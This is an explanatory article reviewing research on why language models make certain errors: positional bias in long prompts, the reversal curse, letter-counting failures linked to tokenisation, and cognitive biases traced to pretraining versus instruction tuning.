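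In an untrained network, attention has no learned preferences, so each token takes an equal average of itself and every token before it. For a text of four tokens, one such layer can be written as a 4×4 matrix M, where row i has 1/i in its first i places and zeros elsewhere. After one layer, token 1 contains only itself, token 2 is half token 1 and half token 2, and token 4 is a quarter of each of the four tokens.

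In the second layer, token 4 averages these four mixtures. Token 1 is in all of them, so its share is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52

Token 4 appears only in its own mixture, so its share is (1/4) / 4 = 0.06. The early tokens gain influence because they also reach the last token indirectly, through every token in between.

Now suppose that a residual connection makes each layer an equal blend of M and the identity matrix I, which leaves every token unchanged. Two layers then give

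((I + M) / 2)² = (I + 2M + M²) / 4

The last row gives (0 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.52) / 4 = 0.26 for token 1 and (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.06) / 4 = 0.39 for token 4. The table shows how much the last token draws from each position.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, averaging only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, averaging only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
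| Two layers with residual connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The last row is U-shaped, although the network has learned nothing.

More layers strengthen the advantage of the beginning. For a very long text and H layers of averaging without residual connections, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at position x, where x runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

influence = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

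With two layers, a token one tenth of the way through the text has 3.3 times the influence of a token halfway through, and with four layers it has 37 times as much.

Chowdhury tested the theory on a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, measuring how strongly a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens affected the network's final state. As predicted, the effect followed a U-shaped curve, stronger for tokens near the beginning and end than for those in the middle. The curve stayed almost the same without the network's position encoding, the component that marks how far apart tokens are. Many researchers had blamed that component for the U shape. The U was deeper in a trained version of the same network, where the strongest position had about 1,000 times the effect of the weakest, compared with about 100 times in the untrained version.

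Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, applied similar reasoning to ten trained models. They measured how much each layer relied on attention and how much on the residual connection, rather than assuming an equal blend. Their predictions of each position's influence had an average error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. When they strengthened or weakened attention in six models, the influence of early and late tokens shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) offers another mathematical account, combining the repeated reuse of early tokens with a built-in preference for recent ones.

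The structural account explains the advantage of the beginning better than that of the end. In Chowdhury's theory, the residual connection boosts the influence of only the last token. The token just before it has the least influence, like position 3 in the table. In a real prompt, the last token usually belongs to the question, and the last document comes before it, so a boost to a single token can't explain why models find answers in that document more easily. Chowdhury found that training spreads the boost back over the final 10% to 15% of the text. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that a position encoding that gives more weight to nearby tokens also increases the influence of recent text, which could explain part of the end's advantage without training.

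### What the training data contribute

A second explanation is that models learn to favour the start and end because of what their training requires. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested this by training two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from random weights on nothing but memory tasks. Each model learned from 100,000 lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns, in one of three ways:

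- In *free recall*, it had to output the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally.
- In *running span*, it had to output only the last few items, between one and seven of them, so the end of the list mattered most.
- In the combined version, it had to do both for each list.

After training on free recall alone, all three models recalled nearly everything, although they tended to begin with the first items. After training on running span alone, they did better on items closer to the end. Training on both tasks gave the two GPT-2 models a U-shaped curve when they recalled the whole list. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but tended to begin from either end of the list.

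The researchers found similar results when models had to fill in missing symbols from a list, a task closer to ordinary pretraining. When the training mixed questions about the whole list with extra questions about its end, the GPT-2 models again had a clear U-shaped curve, and the Llama model had a much weaker one.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, varied the position of the answer. They gave small networks eight items, each followed by a label, and then a ninth item from the same class as at least one of the eight, which the network had to label. The items were lists of random numbers, and the tests used classes absent from training, so the network had to find the answer in the prompt.

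When Wu and colleagues trained networks with the answer equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured the beginning, and more layers made this stronger. When the answer was always in either the first or the last position, two-layer networks with a position encoding did best at both ends and worst in the middle, while those with a causal mask but no position encoding favoured only the beginning. None of the other training patterns tested produced this U-shape.

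### A starting tendency that training can change

The two accounts rest on different measurements, so they don't necessarily conflict, even though one finds the U-shape before training and the other finds it only after certain kinds of training. Chowdhury measured how much each position influences the network's internal state, and says this is not a measure of retrieval accuracy. An untrained network can't answer questions about any part of a text. Salvatore and Wu's teams measured accuracy after training. The design could therefore give every network a starting tendency, which training strengthens, weakens or overrides.

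The free-recall results support this reading. GPT-2 has both a causal mask and residual connections, and Chowdhury found the U-shaped influence in untrained versions. Yet GPT-2 models trained only on free recall recalled items from the middle almost perfectly. The tendency present before training therefore doesn't make the error inevitable, at least for lists of 64 items. The trained models still tended to begin with the first items, even though the task didn't reward this.

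The preference for starting with the first item does seem to depend on the model's design. When Salvatore and colleagues trained T5, which processes its input without a causal mask, on the same free-recall task, it was about equally likely to begin anywhere in the list. A recurrent network, which takes in one item at a time from left to right, began with the first item much as GPT-2 did. This is close to the test for an architecture-specific effect because models with different designs did the same task, although T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its mask.

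Experiments on larger models also separate primacy from recency. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaDA, a model that generates text by filling in blanks and has no causal mask. The researchers gave it 50 solved examples followed by a question, and grouped the ten useful examples in one block. LLaDA did best when the block came just before the question, and its accuracy fell steadily as the block moved further away. Putting the block at the beginning gave no strong advantage. When the researchers moved the question, the best place for the useful examples moved with it.

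LLaDA's results fit the idea that primacy comes largely from the causal mask, while the preference for nearby text has other causes. One is probably that nearby words are often enough to predict a missing one, so training rewards relying on them. But LLaDA's training data and objective also differ from those of the models it was compared with, so its lack of primacy can't be attributed to the mask alone.

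The same study also gives reason for caution about the structural account. Piskorz and colleagues measured how much each example influenced the answer and found a U-shaped pattern in every model, including LLaDA. U-shaped influence can therefore occur without a causal mask, and it need not produce U-shaped accuracy.

Training can also reduce the effect in a model that already has it. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the model Hunyuan-A13B through further training on long texts. At first, the model had the most trouble retrieving facts placed 30% to 80% of the way through a text, but this difficulty shrank as training continued. Chowdhury found the opposite in ordinary pretraining, where the U-shaped influence deepened. Both results could hold if ordinary text rarely requires a model to retrieve something from far back in the middle,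 but neither study tested that.

### Is the curve copied from human memory?

Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, proposes that the curve comes from people, though indirectly. Janik gave GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text, lists of up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then some unrelated text, then a sentence to complete about one of the people. GPT-J was most accurate for facts near the start and end of the list, as people are. Also like people, it recalled a fact better when the list added details about it, and repeating the list helped more after a gap than immediately.

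Janik considers two explanations. The network might work somewhat like human memory, or people might write in ways that suit their own memories, so that models learn the resulting patterns from text. Janik favours the second. Writers plausibly put important information where readers will remember it, and Wu and colleagues showed that a network can learn to favour both ends if the answers are always there. But even then, the model would be learning where writers put information rather than copying people's memory lapses, so the error would be a training-data artefact, not an inherited human error in the strict sense.

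The resemblance is not evidence that models learned the pattern from human writing, because the same curve appears when there is no human writing to copy. Salvatore and colleagues produced it with random lists of nouns, Wu and colleagues with random numbers, and Chowdhury found a U-shaped influence in networks that had never been trained. A U is also a simple shape, and any system that favours the start for one reason and the end for another will produce it.

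People also have to recall the list from memory, whereas a model still has it in the prompt. Models told to imitate human memory can come close to people's scores while making different mistakes, so a similar curve doesn't imply a similar process.

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that people and models developed the same curve independently, perhaps because both have to recall recent items and whole sequences. Recent information is often more likely to be needed again, so favouring it can be a sensible adaptation. They also cite theoretical work showing that starting from the beginning can be the best strategy for recalling a whole list. The experiments show that these demands are enough to produce the curve in small models, but not that they cause it in people or commercial chatbots.

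### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would be to train the same network on two large bodies of ordinary text that differ only in where the information needed for later predictions appears. If spreading that information evenly removed the weakness in the middle, the data would be the main cause in practice. If the weakness remained, the case for a structural cause would be much stronger. Salvatore's and Wu's teams have run this kind of experiment only with small models and artificial tasks.

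A complementary experiment would train networks on the same text with and without a causal mask. If the structural account is right, the advantage of text at the beginning should shrink without the mask, while the advantage of text near the question could remain. Herasimchyk and colleagues have already shown how to shift the influence of early and late tokens in a trained model. Measuring whether the model's retrieval accuracy shifts in the same way would test the link between influence and error, which has not yet been established.

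Testing Janik's proposal requires training one model on human writing and another on program-generated text that places information without regard to human memory. Both sets of text would have to make the same demands on recent and distant information, because those demands alone can create the curve. If only the model trained on human writing did badly in the middle, that would be evidence that the weakness came from people.

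## Which failures come from word pieces and left-to-right training?

People often attribute two other failures to how language models are built. A model that has learned who a celebrity's mother is may be unable to name that woman's son, and a model that can write a good essay may miscount the r's in "strawberry". People rarely make either mistake, so neither looks inherited from humans, but the tokeniser, the network design, the training objective and the data are all still possible causes.

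### Knowing a fact in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question about B whose answer is A. They asked GPT-4 questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is (Mary Lee Pfeiffer), and then the reverse, such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. GPT-4 answered 79% of the first type correctly and 33% of the second.

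Celebrities are an imperfect test because the web contains far more about them than about their parents. According to the news site The Decoder, Owain Evans, who managed the project, explained that text is much more likely to describe Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother than Cruise as Pfeiffer's son.

The better evidence comes from tests with invented people. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains, the researchers had GPT-4 write names and descriptions, then paired them at random so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Models trained further on sentences such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" could not name its composer when asked, and the right name was no more likely than a random one. Yet models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, as *The Reversal Curse* also notes. Their difficulty was in retrieving facts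 learned in training.

### Why one direction doesn't teach the other

A model trained on "A is B" learns to give B a high probability after A. To answer the reversed question, it must give A a high probability after B. Training on the sentence doesn't teach it to do that, because it predicts A before it sees B.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof of the reversal curse for a simplified one-layer network. Training on text where B follows A drives the probability of B after A towards 1, but the probability of A after B never rises above chance. This is because the network stores the link from A to B and the link from B to A in separate weights, and the training strengthens only the first.

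English word order does not cause this blind spot. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that the next-token objective treats a body of text the same way forwards and backwards, so a model trained on reversed text should have the opposite blind spot.

The problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare, so a rare fact may appear in only one direction. The researchers trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact, so that the models saw facts in both directions. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

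### Filling in blanks

Other training objectives can provide that practice without reversing the text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. The two models also differ in other ways, so there is better evidence that the objective matters in the paper's other result, where a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

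Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, worked out which part of such training is necessary, using two methods. In the first, a network without a causal mask filled in blanked-out words. In the second, an ordinary left-to-right model read a sentence with some words blanked out, then had to predict the complete sentence. If the blank hid the name at the start, the model had to produce that name after processing the description, while still working from left to right.

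They then repeated the training without ever blanking out the name. The table shows the percentage of reversed questions the models answered correctly.

| | Network without a causal mask | Left-to-right model with blanked copy | Name never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60 | 17 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86 | 45 | 0 |

Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero throughout, although they had seen many other facts in both directions. The last column shows that removing the causal mask isn't enough, because training must at some point require the model to produce the name itself. The middle column shows that removing the mask isn't necessary either. For nonsense words and celebrities, the first two columns come from different pretrained models, so they don't show which method is better.

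Coda-Forno and colleagues also checked whether a successful model had stored one fact that it could use in both directions. The model's internal activity for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the change in activity between a fact and its reverse. In the left-to-right model, the classifier couldn't distinguish that change from the change between two unrelated facts. They conclude that the models stored the two directions as separate entries, but the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complex connection remains possible.

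The reversal curse is also much weaker in masked diffusion models such as LLaDA, which can fill in blanks in any order. Jeon and colleagues point out that practice with blanks is only part of the reason. Blanking out A gives "[blank] is B", where the clue is to the right of the blank. The reversed question is "B is [blank]", where the clue is to the left. In their one-layer model, the clue adds this much to the score for A:

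contribution = α × Y

Y is how strongly B suggests A, and α is how much attention the blank position gives to B. Many modern models use position only to adjust attention, so moving B changes α but not Y. Training with B on the right therefore increases Y, which the model can also use when B is on the left. Jeon and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores for the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together. Experiments on LLaDA and Dream, another large diffusion model, fitted the theory.

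This is compatible with a model storing one value for A suggesting B and a separate value for B suggesting A. Random blanking trains both values because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B.

### One symbol or two name tokens

Wang and Sun (2025) showed in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that even standard left-to-right networks can learn to reverse facts under artificial conditions. They represented each person by a single symbol. They trained the networks on relationships in both directions for one group of people and in only one direction for another, then tested them on the missing direction. The networks usually ranked the right answer at or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first.

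Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and surname, with ten people sharing each token. Accuracy on reversed facts was 0%, regardless of the network's depth.

There are two proposed reasons. The first is that a network recognises a name in its lower layers when reading it but assembles the name in its upper layers when producing it, and nothing in training ensures that both sets of layers represent the same person. Cognitive scientists call the general difficulty of joining information about one thing *the binding problem*. The second is that learning about one person changes what the network stores about people with similar names.

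Wang and Sun redesigned a network to predict whole concepts instead of tokens, and it learned to reverse facts. It did worse when more people shared a name, but improved with memory layers that kept similar names apart. However, Wang and Sun had to specify where the network represented each concept, which would be hard to do for ordinary text.

### A fix that changes only the text

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, left both the network and the objective unchanged. They took a Llama model with one billion parameters and 100 invented married couples, and trained it on three kinds of statement, here for Alice and Bob:

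- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

None of the training examples states that Bob's wife is Alice. After this training, the model correctly answered about half of the questions asking who a man's wife was, compared with almost none when it had learned only who each woman's husband was. Results for parents and children were similar.

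The wording mattered a great deal. When the second statement was just "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse direction. It often answered that the wife of Bob is Bob, apparently because it had learned to copy the name in the question. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on one training setting. Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% for one token to about 50% for two and 10% for three. This drop fits Wang and Sun's finding that multi-token names are a large part of the problem.

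The successful recipe resembles blank-filling in that "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" also makes the model produce the wife's name, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found to be essential. The model then needs to make only a small inference, from "Alice's husband" to "Bob".

This result makes "architectural" a poor label for the reversal curse. The label would fit only if changing the network design alone removed the curse. Wang and Sun's successful redesign also changed the training objective, and several changes to the design alone, including extra layers and memory layers, did not help. The same left-to-right network can learn the reverse direction if it is trained on different text or exercises.

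The reversal curse is best described as a structural failure caused by the training objective, rather than a training-data artefact. It shows up wherever the data state a fact in only one direction. The model has failed to learn something that follows from a true statement; it has not learned a misleading pattern. It would fail in the same way if every sentence in its training text were correct.

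### Do people have the same blind spot?

People find some learned sequences hard to reverse. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. For simple pairs, though, experiments suggest a much weaker asymmetry in people than in models, if there is one at all.

*Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to choose one item when shown another. On some trials, the reverse of a learned link would have misled them. For example, they might learn to choose B after A, but C rather than A after B. They did worse on these trials than on comparable trials without a conflict, which suggests that they had formed the link from B back to A without being taught it. The effect remained when there was a one-second gap between the two items.

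In *Cling together, swing together?*, people who had learned to associate names with adjectives chose the right adjective for a name 58% and 61% of the time for the two pairs, and the right name for an adjective 55% and 57% of the time. The gap is small, and the researchers were studying something else. Order can matter more for longer sequences. *Sleep Enforces the Temporal Order in Memory* (2007) tested people's recall of word triplets in both directions and concluded that sleep strengthens the original order.

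None of these experiments gave people the sentences that models learned from, so the comparison is rough. Still, models trained on sentences about invented celebrities did no better than chance in the reverse direction, while people readily form at least some reverse links. It is therefore very unlikely that models inherited such a severe failure from people.

### How tokens hide letters

One common tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The network receives a number for each piece, and the numbers don't show which letters the pieces contain. To count the r's, the model must already have learned how each piece is spelled, for instance from text in which people spell words out. The split varies between tokenisers, and sometimes with the characters around the word.

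*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models' internal representations of tokens include some information about spelling. Researchers disagree about how much of the counting problem the tokeniser explains.

### Giving each letter its own token

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, found that tokenisation has a large effect on counting accuracy. They gave GPT-4o mini random strings made of two letters and asked how often each letter occurred. They had no access to the tokeniser, so they changed the tokens by reformatting the strings. Letters with nothing between them form tokens of two to four letters, while putting each letter in quotation marks makes it a separate token. The model either answered immediately or kept a written running count. The table gives the percentage of correct counts of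 the letter a.

| | 10–20 letters, immediate | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, immediate | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run together | 30 | 46 | 6 | 2 |
| Spaces between letters | 46 | 58 | 8 | 11 |
| Commas between letters | 56 | 55 | 10 | 28 |
| Commas and quotation marks | 51 | 97 | 8 | 56 |

When the model kept a running count, putting each letter in its own token roughly doubled its accuracy on the shorter strings and raised it from almost zero to 56% on the longer ones. When letters were run together in the longer strings, all the model's mistakes were undercounts, as expected if it missed letters inside tokens. Separating the letters with commas also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, from 86% to 95% on the shorter strings and from 51% to 91% on the longer ones.

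The tokeniser is only one obstacle. Even with each letter separated, GPT-4o mini got fewer than one in ten of the longer strings right when it answered immediately. The researchers attribute this to the network's fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it answers. Writing a running count lets it store each intermediate total as text.

In contrast, Xu and Ma (2024) conclude in *LLM The Genius Paradox* that the tokeniser does not explain these failures. They tested models on 500 English words, asking, for example, how many times a given letter occurred. GPT-4o answered 82% of those questions correctly, while eight open models scored between 27% and 61%. Forcing the open models to process each word as single-letter tokens did not help, and often made them slightly worse.

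That conclusion goes too far, because those models were trained on ordinary tokens and rarely processed words one letter at a time. Splitting words into letters only at test time removes the original obstacle but makes the input unfamiliar. A model trained on letters from the start might do much better. The two studies also differ in their material and in how the models counted. The biggest gains from separating letters came when GPT-4o mini kept a running count.

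### Do awkward splits predict the errors?

Uzan and Pinter tested seven models on unaltered words. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from ordinary text and asked the models to count letters or find their positions, answering with only a number. GPT-4o counted letters correctly 89% of the time, but it located a letter's first occurrence only 65% of the time and its last only 63%.

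When GPT-4o counted how often a letter occurred in a word, its accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (0.01) and very little with their average length (−0.08). Accuracy correlated more strongly with the count itself (−0.34), and GPT-4o was more likely to be wrong when the letter occurred more often. On questions about a letter's position, the best predictor of GPT-4o's accuracy was the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of about −0.25. Long tokens evidently interfere more with locating a letter than with counting it.

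These correlations don't rule out the tokeniser as a cause of counting errors. All the words had gone through a tokeniser, so the correlations compare only different ways of splitting them. A model that can't inspect the letters and usually guesses "one" would also do worse as the true number rises, however the words are split. Uzan and Pinter did find that models tend to undercount.

To settle whether tokens cause the miscounting, researchers would need to train the same network twice on the same text, once with ordinary tokens and once with letters. If the network trained on letters still miscounted, the training objective or the limited number of layers would be the more likely cause.

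### Words that people find and models miss

Word puzzles are better than letter counting for comparing what people and models find difficult, because people can easily count the letters in a short word. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and the player lists words of at least four letters that use only those seven, with repeats allowed, and include one compulsory letter. The researchers knew how many of 10,000 players had found each word, though players could use hints.

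One study tested Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini in 39 configurations. At their best settings, GPT-5-mini found 68% of the words, Claude Haiku 57% and the largest Qwen model 23%. Words that were hard for people tended to be hard for models too, but the correlation was only 0.28 to 0.42.

Some words that were easy for people were hard for the models. On average, 91% of players found "data" and 89% found "papa", but the models found them only 6% and 4% of the time. Claude and GPT models usually missed "data" too, so the much weaker Qwen models, which made up 30 of the 39 configurations, don't explain all the misses. "Data" was a possible answer in five puzzles, so the nine Claude and GPT configurations had 45 chances to find it. The 6% rate means that all 39 configurations together found it only 12 times, so Claude and GPT must have missed it at least 33 times.

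Tuck and Verma suggest that models favour likely letter patterns and miss valid words with unusual ones, but they did not test this. The ten words they list as typical failures, including "toon", "ammo" and "illicit", all repeat a letter, so the models may have tended to avoid reusing letters even though the instructions allowed it.

The tokeniser doesn't explain the pattern well. In the Qwen family, the number of tokens in a word added nothing to predictions based on its length. No model's final list contained a word with a forbidden letter, so the models could evidently check letters well enough, and their main difficulty was producing the words.

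### Current models, reasoning and tools

Models that reason before answering have nearly solved letter counting in ordinary words. Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored close to 100% on all four of their tasks when it worked through the problem first. Puzzles that require a search for words are harder. Reasoning raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 79% on average, on a measure that rewards finding more valid words and listing fewer invalid ones, but even the best model configuration missed about a third of the answers. The models tested on these puzzles included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, both small models from 2025, so today's leading models probably do better.

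The reversal curse is harder to track in current models. The 2026 experiments by Ma's and Coda-Forno's teams show that ordinary next-token training still produces it, but the models they tested had at most four billion parameters. The well-known figures for celebrities' parents are from 2023. A much larger model may have seen more facts in both directions, which would raise its score even if it learns the same way.

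Reasoning and tools mostly work around these failures. When a model spells out a word, each letter becomes a separate token that it can count, but its tokeniser stays the same. A Python program counts the characters directly. A search engine can find a page that names Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, which puts the fact in the model's prompt, and models have never had much trouble using facts from the prompt in either direction.

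A workaround also helps only if the model uses it. Xu and Ma tested models specialised in programming, which solved the counting tasks when told to write Python code but still got many of them wrong when asked the same questions in plain English.

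## How can an error be traced to data, design or later training?

Comparing finished models from different developers gives poor evidence about what causes their mistakes, because the models usually differ in training text, network design, tokeniser and post-training at once. Researchers learn more by changing one part of training and keeping the rest the same. Post-training is the least expensive stage to change, so most experiments on human-like biases start there.

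### Before and after instruction training

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared three families of models before and after instruction training. One test was for the certainty effect, people's tendency to give up some expected winnings for a sure thing. In the control version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, both chances are four times as high, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The first option is worth more on average both times ($800 against $750, then $3,200 against $3,000), but many people switch to the second when it becomes certain.

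The bias score is the share of answers that pick the second option in the treatment version minus the share in the control, so a model with shares of 90% and 70% scores 0.20. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the original model scored 0.00, a version trained on instructions scored 0.24, and a later version that also learned from people's ratings scored 0.67. OpenAI has not published everything that changed between those versions. T5's rise, from 0.09 to 0.17, was not statistically significant. Belief bias on invalid arguments rose clearly in all three families.

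A model that scores low before instruction training may still have a bias. In another of the tests, the original GPT-3 almost always chose whichever option came last, and a model that ignores the content of the options can't show a human-like preference between them. When the researchers showed the untuned Mistral examples of the question format, using unrelated choices such as a white or a black shirt, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31. That was about as high as the instruction-trained version's score without examples, so instruction training may have revealed a bias that Mistral already had. The other untuned models still scored close to zero with examples.

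Post-training can also weaken a bias. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that instruction-trained models showed a weaker preference for the first option in a list than their base models did. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes earlier work in which intuitive mistakes made by older GPT models diminished or disappeared in ChatGPT.

Post-training may more consistently narrow the range of a model's answers. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the same models as stand-ins for human annotators. The post-trained versions were further from people's views on average, but their answers varied much less. The paper calls this soft evidence. The finding fits the idea that models exaggerate some human biases by giving one answer where people would give several.

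### Swapping the instruction data

Three researchers from the first study, including Yonatan Belinkov, then tested whether a bias comes from the base model or from the instruction data. They used a method called *cross-tuning*, in which they trained each of two base models on both its own instruction data and the other's. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because both have public training data and their biases had moved in different directions after instruction training. OLMo's instruction set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's, Flan, covers over 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match Tulu-2.

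They trained each of the four combinations three times, which gave 12 models. Each run used a different random seed, which affects the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights being trained. They tested each model for 32 biases, the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' battery plus the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments.

Three copies of T5 that were trained on the same Flan data and differed only in random seed scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about any one bias. Averaging the three runs helped, but the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the original instruction-trained models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

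The table gives average scores for three of the biases. Itzhak and colleagues treat scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero.

| | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

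The framing effect and belief bias depended mostly on the base model, and changing the instruction data made little difference. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, depended instead on the instruction data.

To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers turned each model's scores into a *bias vector*, a list of 32 numbers that places the model at a point in a 32-dimensional space. Models with similar biases are close together. The researchers then grouped the points by base model and by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping kept similar models together. One measure was the silhouette score. For each model, it uses

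silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b the average distance to models in the other group. The average over all models would be near 1 for two tight, distant groups and near 0 for groups that overlap completely.

The next table gives these averages. The second column uses a more detailed vector of 6,000 numbers, one for each of the 200 scenarios per bias, across 30 biases. The last row comes from K-means, an algorithm that here sorts the models into two groups by similarity, without information about how they were made.

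| Grouping | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data, though the grouping was weak. On the 32 scores, models were on average about 11% closer to others with the same base than to those with the other base. For instruction data, the difference was about 4%.

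The last column shows a check on six models that other teams had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, using either Tulu-2 or another set of conversations called ShareGPT. The pattern was the same, but six models are too few for strong statistical evidence. They can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect grouping would occur by chance one time in ten.

The check is still useful because those teams had adjusted all the models' weights. For the main experiment, Itzhak and colleagues saved computing time by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. This lighter training may have led them to underestimate the influence of instruction data. T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments after its original training on the full Flan set, but only 0.10 after their shorter training.

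### What "planted in pretraining" leaves open

The cross-tuning experiment can't show what caused the biases that the paper's title describes as "planted in pretraining". OLMo and T5 learned from different corpora and have different tokenisers and sizes. OLMo has a causal mask and learned to predict the next token, while T5 processes its input without one and learned to fill in gaps. Any of these differences could explain why models with the same base have similar biases.

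Comparing Llama 2 and Mistral narrows the possible causes a little. Both process text from left to right, have similar designs and learned to predict the next token, so the differences between them are more likely to come from their data. But their developers haven't released the training data, so outsiders can't check which text might be responsible.

The biases were also barely visible right after pretraining. OLMo's and T5's belief-bias scores on valid arguments were both near zero, although one later fell and the other rose. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which later training brings out. The untuned Mistral's response to a few examples gives this idea some support, but they did not measure latent bias directly.

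Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through four stages of training, which avoided comparing different base models. They studied arbitrary preferences rather than mistakes. After its first round of instruction training, the model always answered "Monarch" when told to choose a random popular butterfly. It still did so 93% of the time when the question came in everyday settings, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it answered 42 73% of the time, but only 13% of the time when the setting changed. Vo and colleagues call a preference deep if it persists across settings and shallow if it weakens.

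Across 4,442 such questions, the model had a deep preference on 9.8% after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of post-training, while shallow preferences rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The strongest deep preferences usually matched the base model's preferred answer, but most of the shallowest did not. Pretraining may therefore set the stable tendencies while post-training adds many that depend on the wording, which would explain how both of Itzhak's results could hold. However, the questions came from the model's own instruction data, which may have made the effect of instruction training look larger than it would on other topics.

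A bias that first appears in post-training can come from pretraining. Developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model, a second network that scores the main model's answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes how raters' biases can enter the reward model and then spread to the main model. But *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models also carry biases from the base models they are built on. Comparing the main model before and after post-training would not distinguish these two routes.

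### Tests that separate the causes

No single experiment separates every cause. The table lists seven tests, what the causes predict for each, and the main gap that remains.

| Test | What the causes predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the corpus, keep the design | Removing people's mistakes weakens an inherited error. A training-data artefact weakens if the misleading pattern goes. Structural failures remain, and so do convergent errors if the task is the same. | The cut may change the corpus in other ways, so researchers should also try removing the same amount of other text. |
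| Change the design, keep the corpus | An architecture-specific failure disappears. Errors from the data, tokeniser or objective remain. | The new design may learn the same text less well. |
| Inspect the untrained network | A tendency that comes from the design is already there. Nothing learned is. | Training may remove the tendency or strengthen it. |
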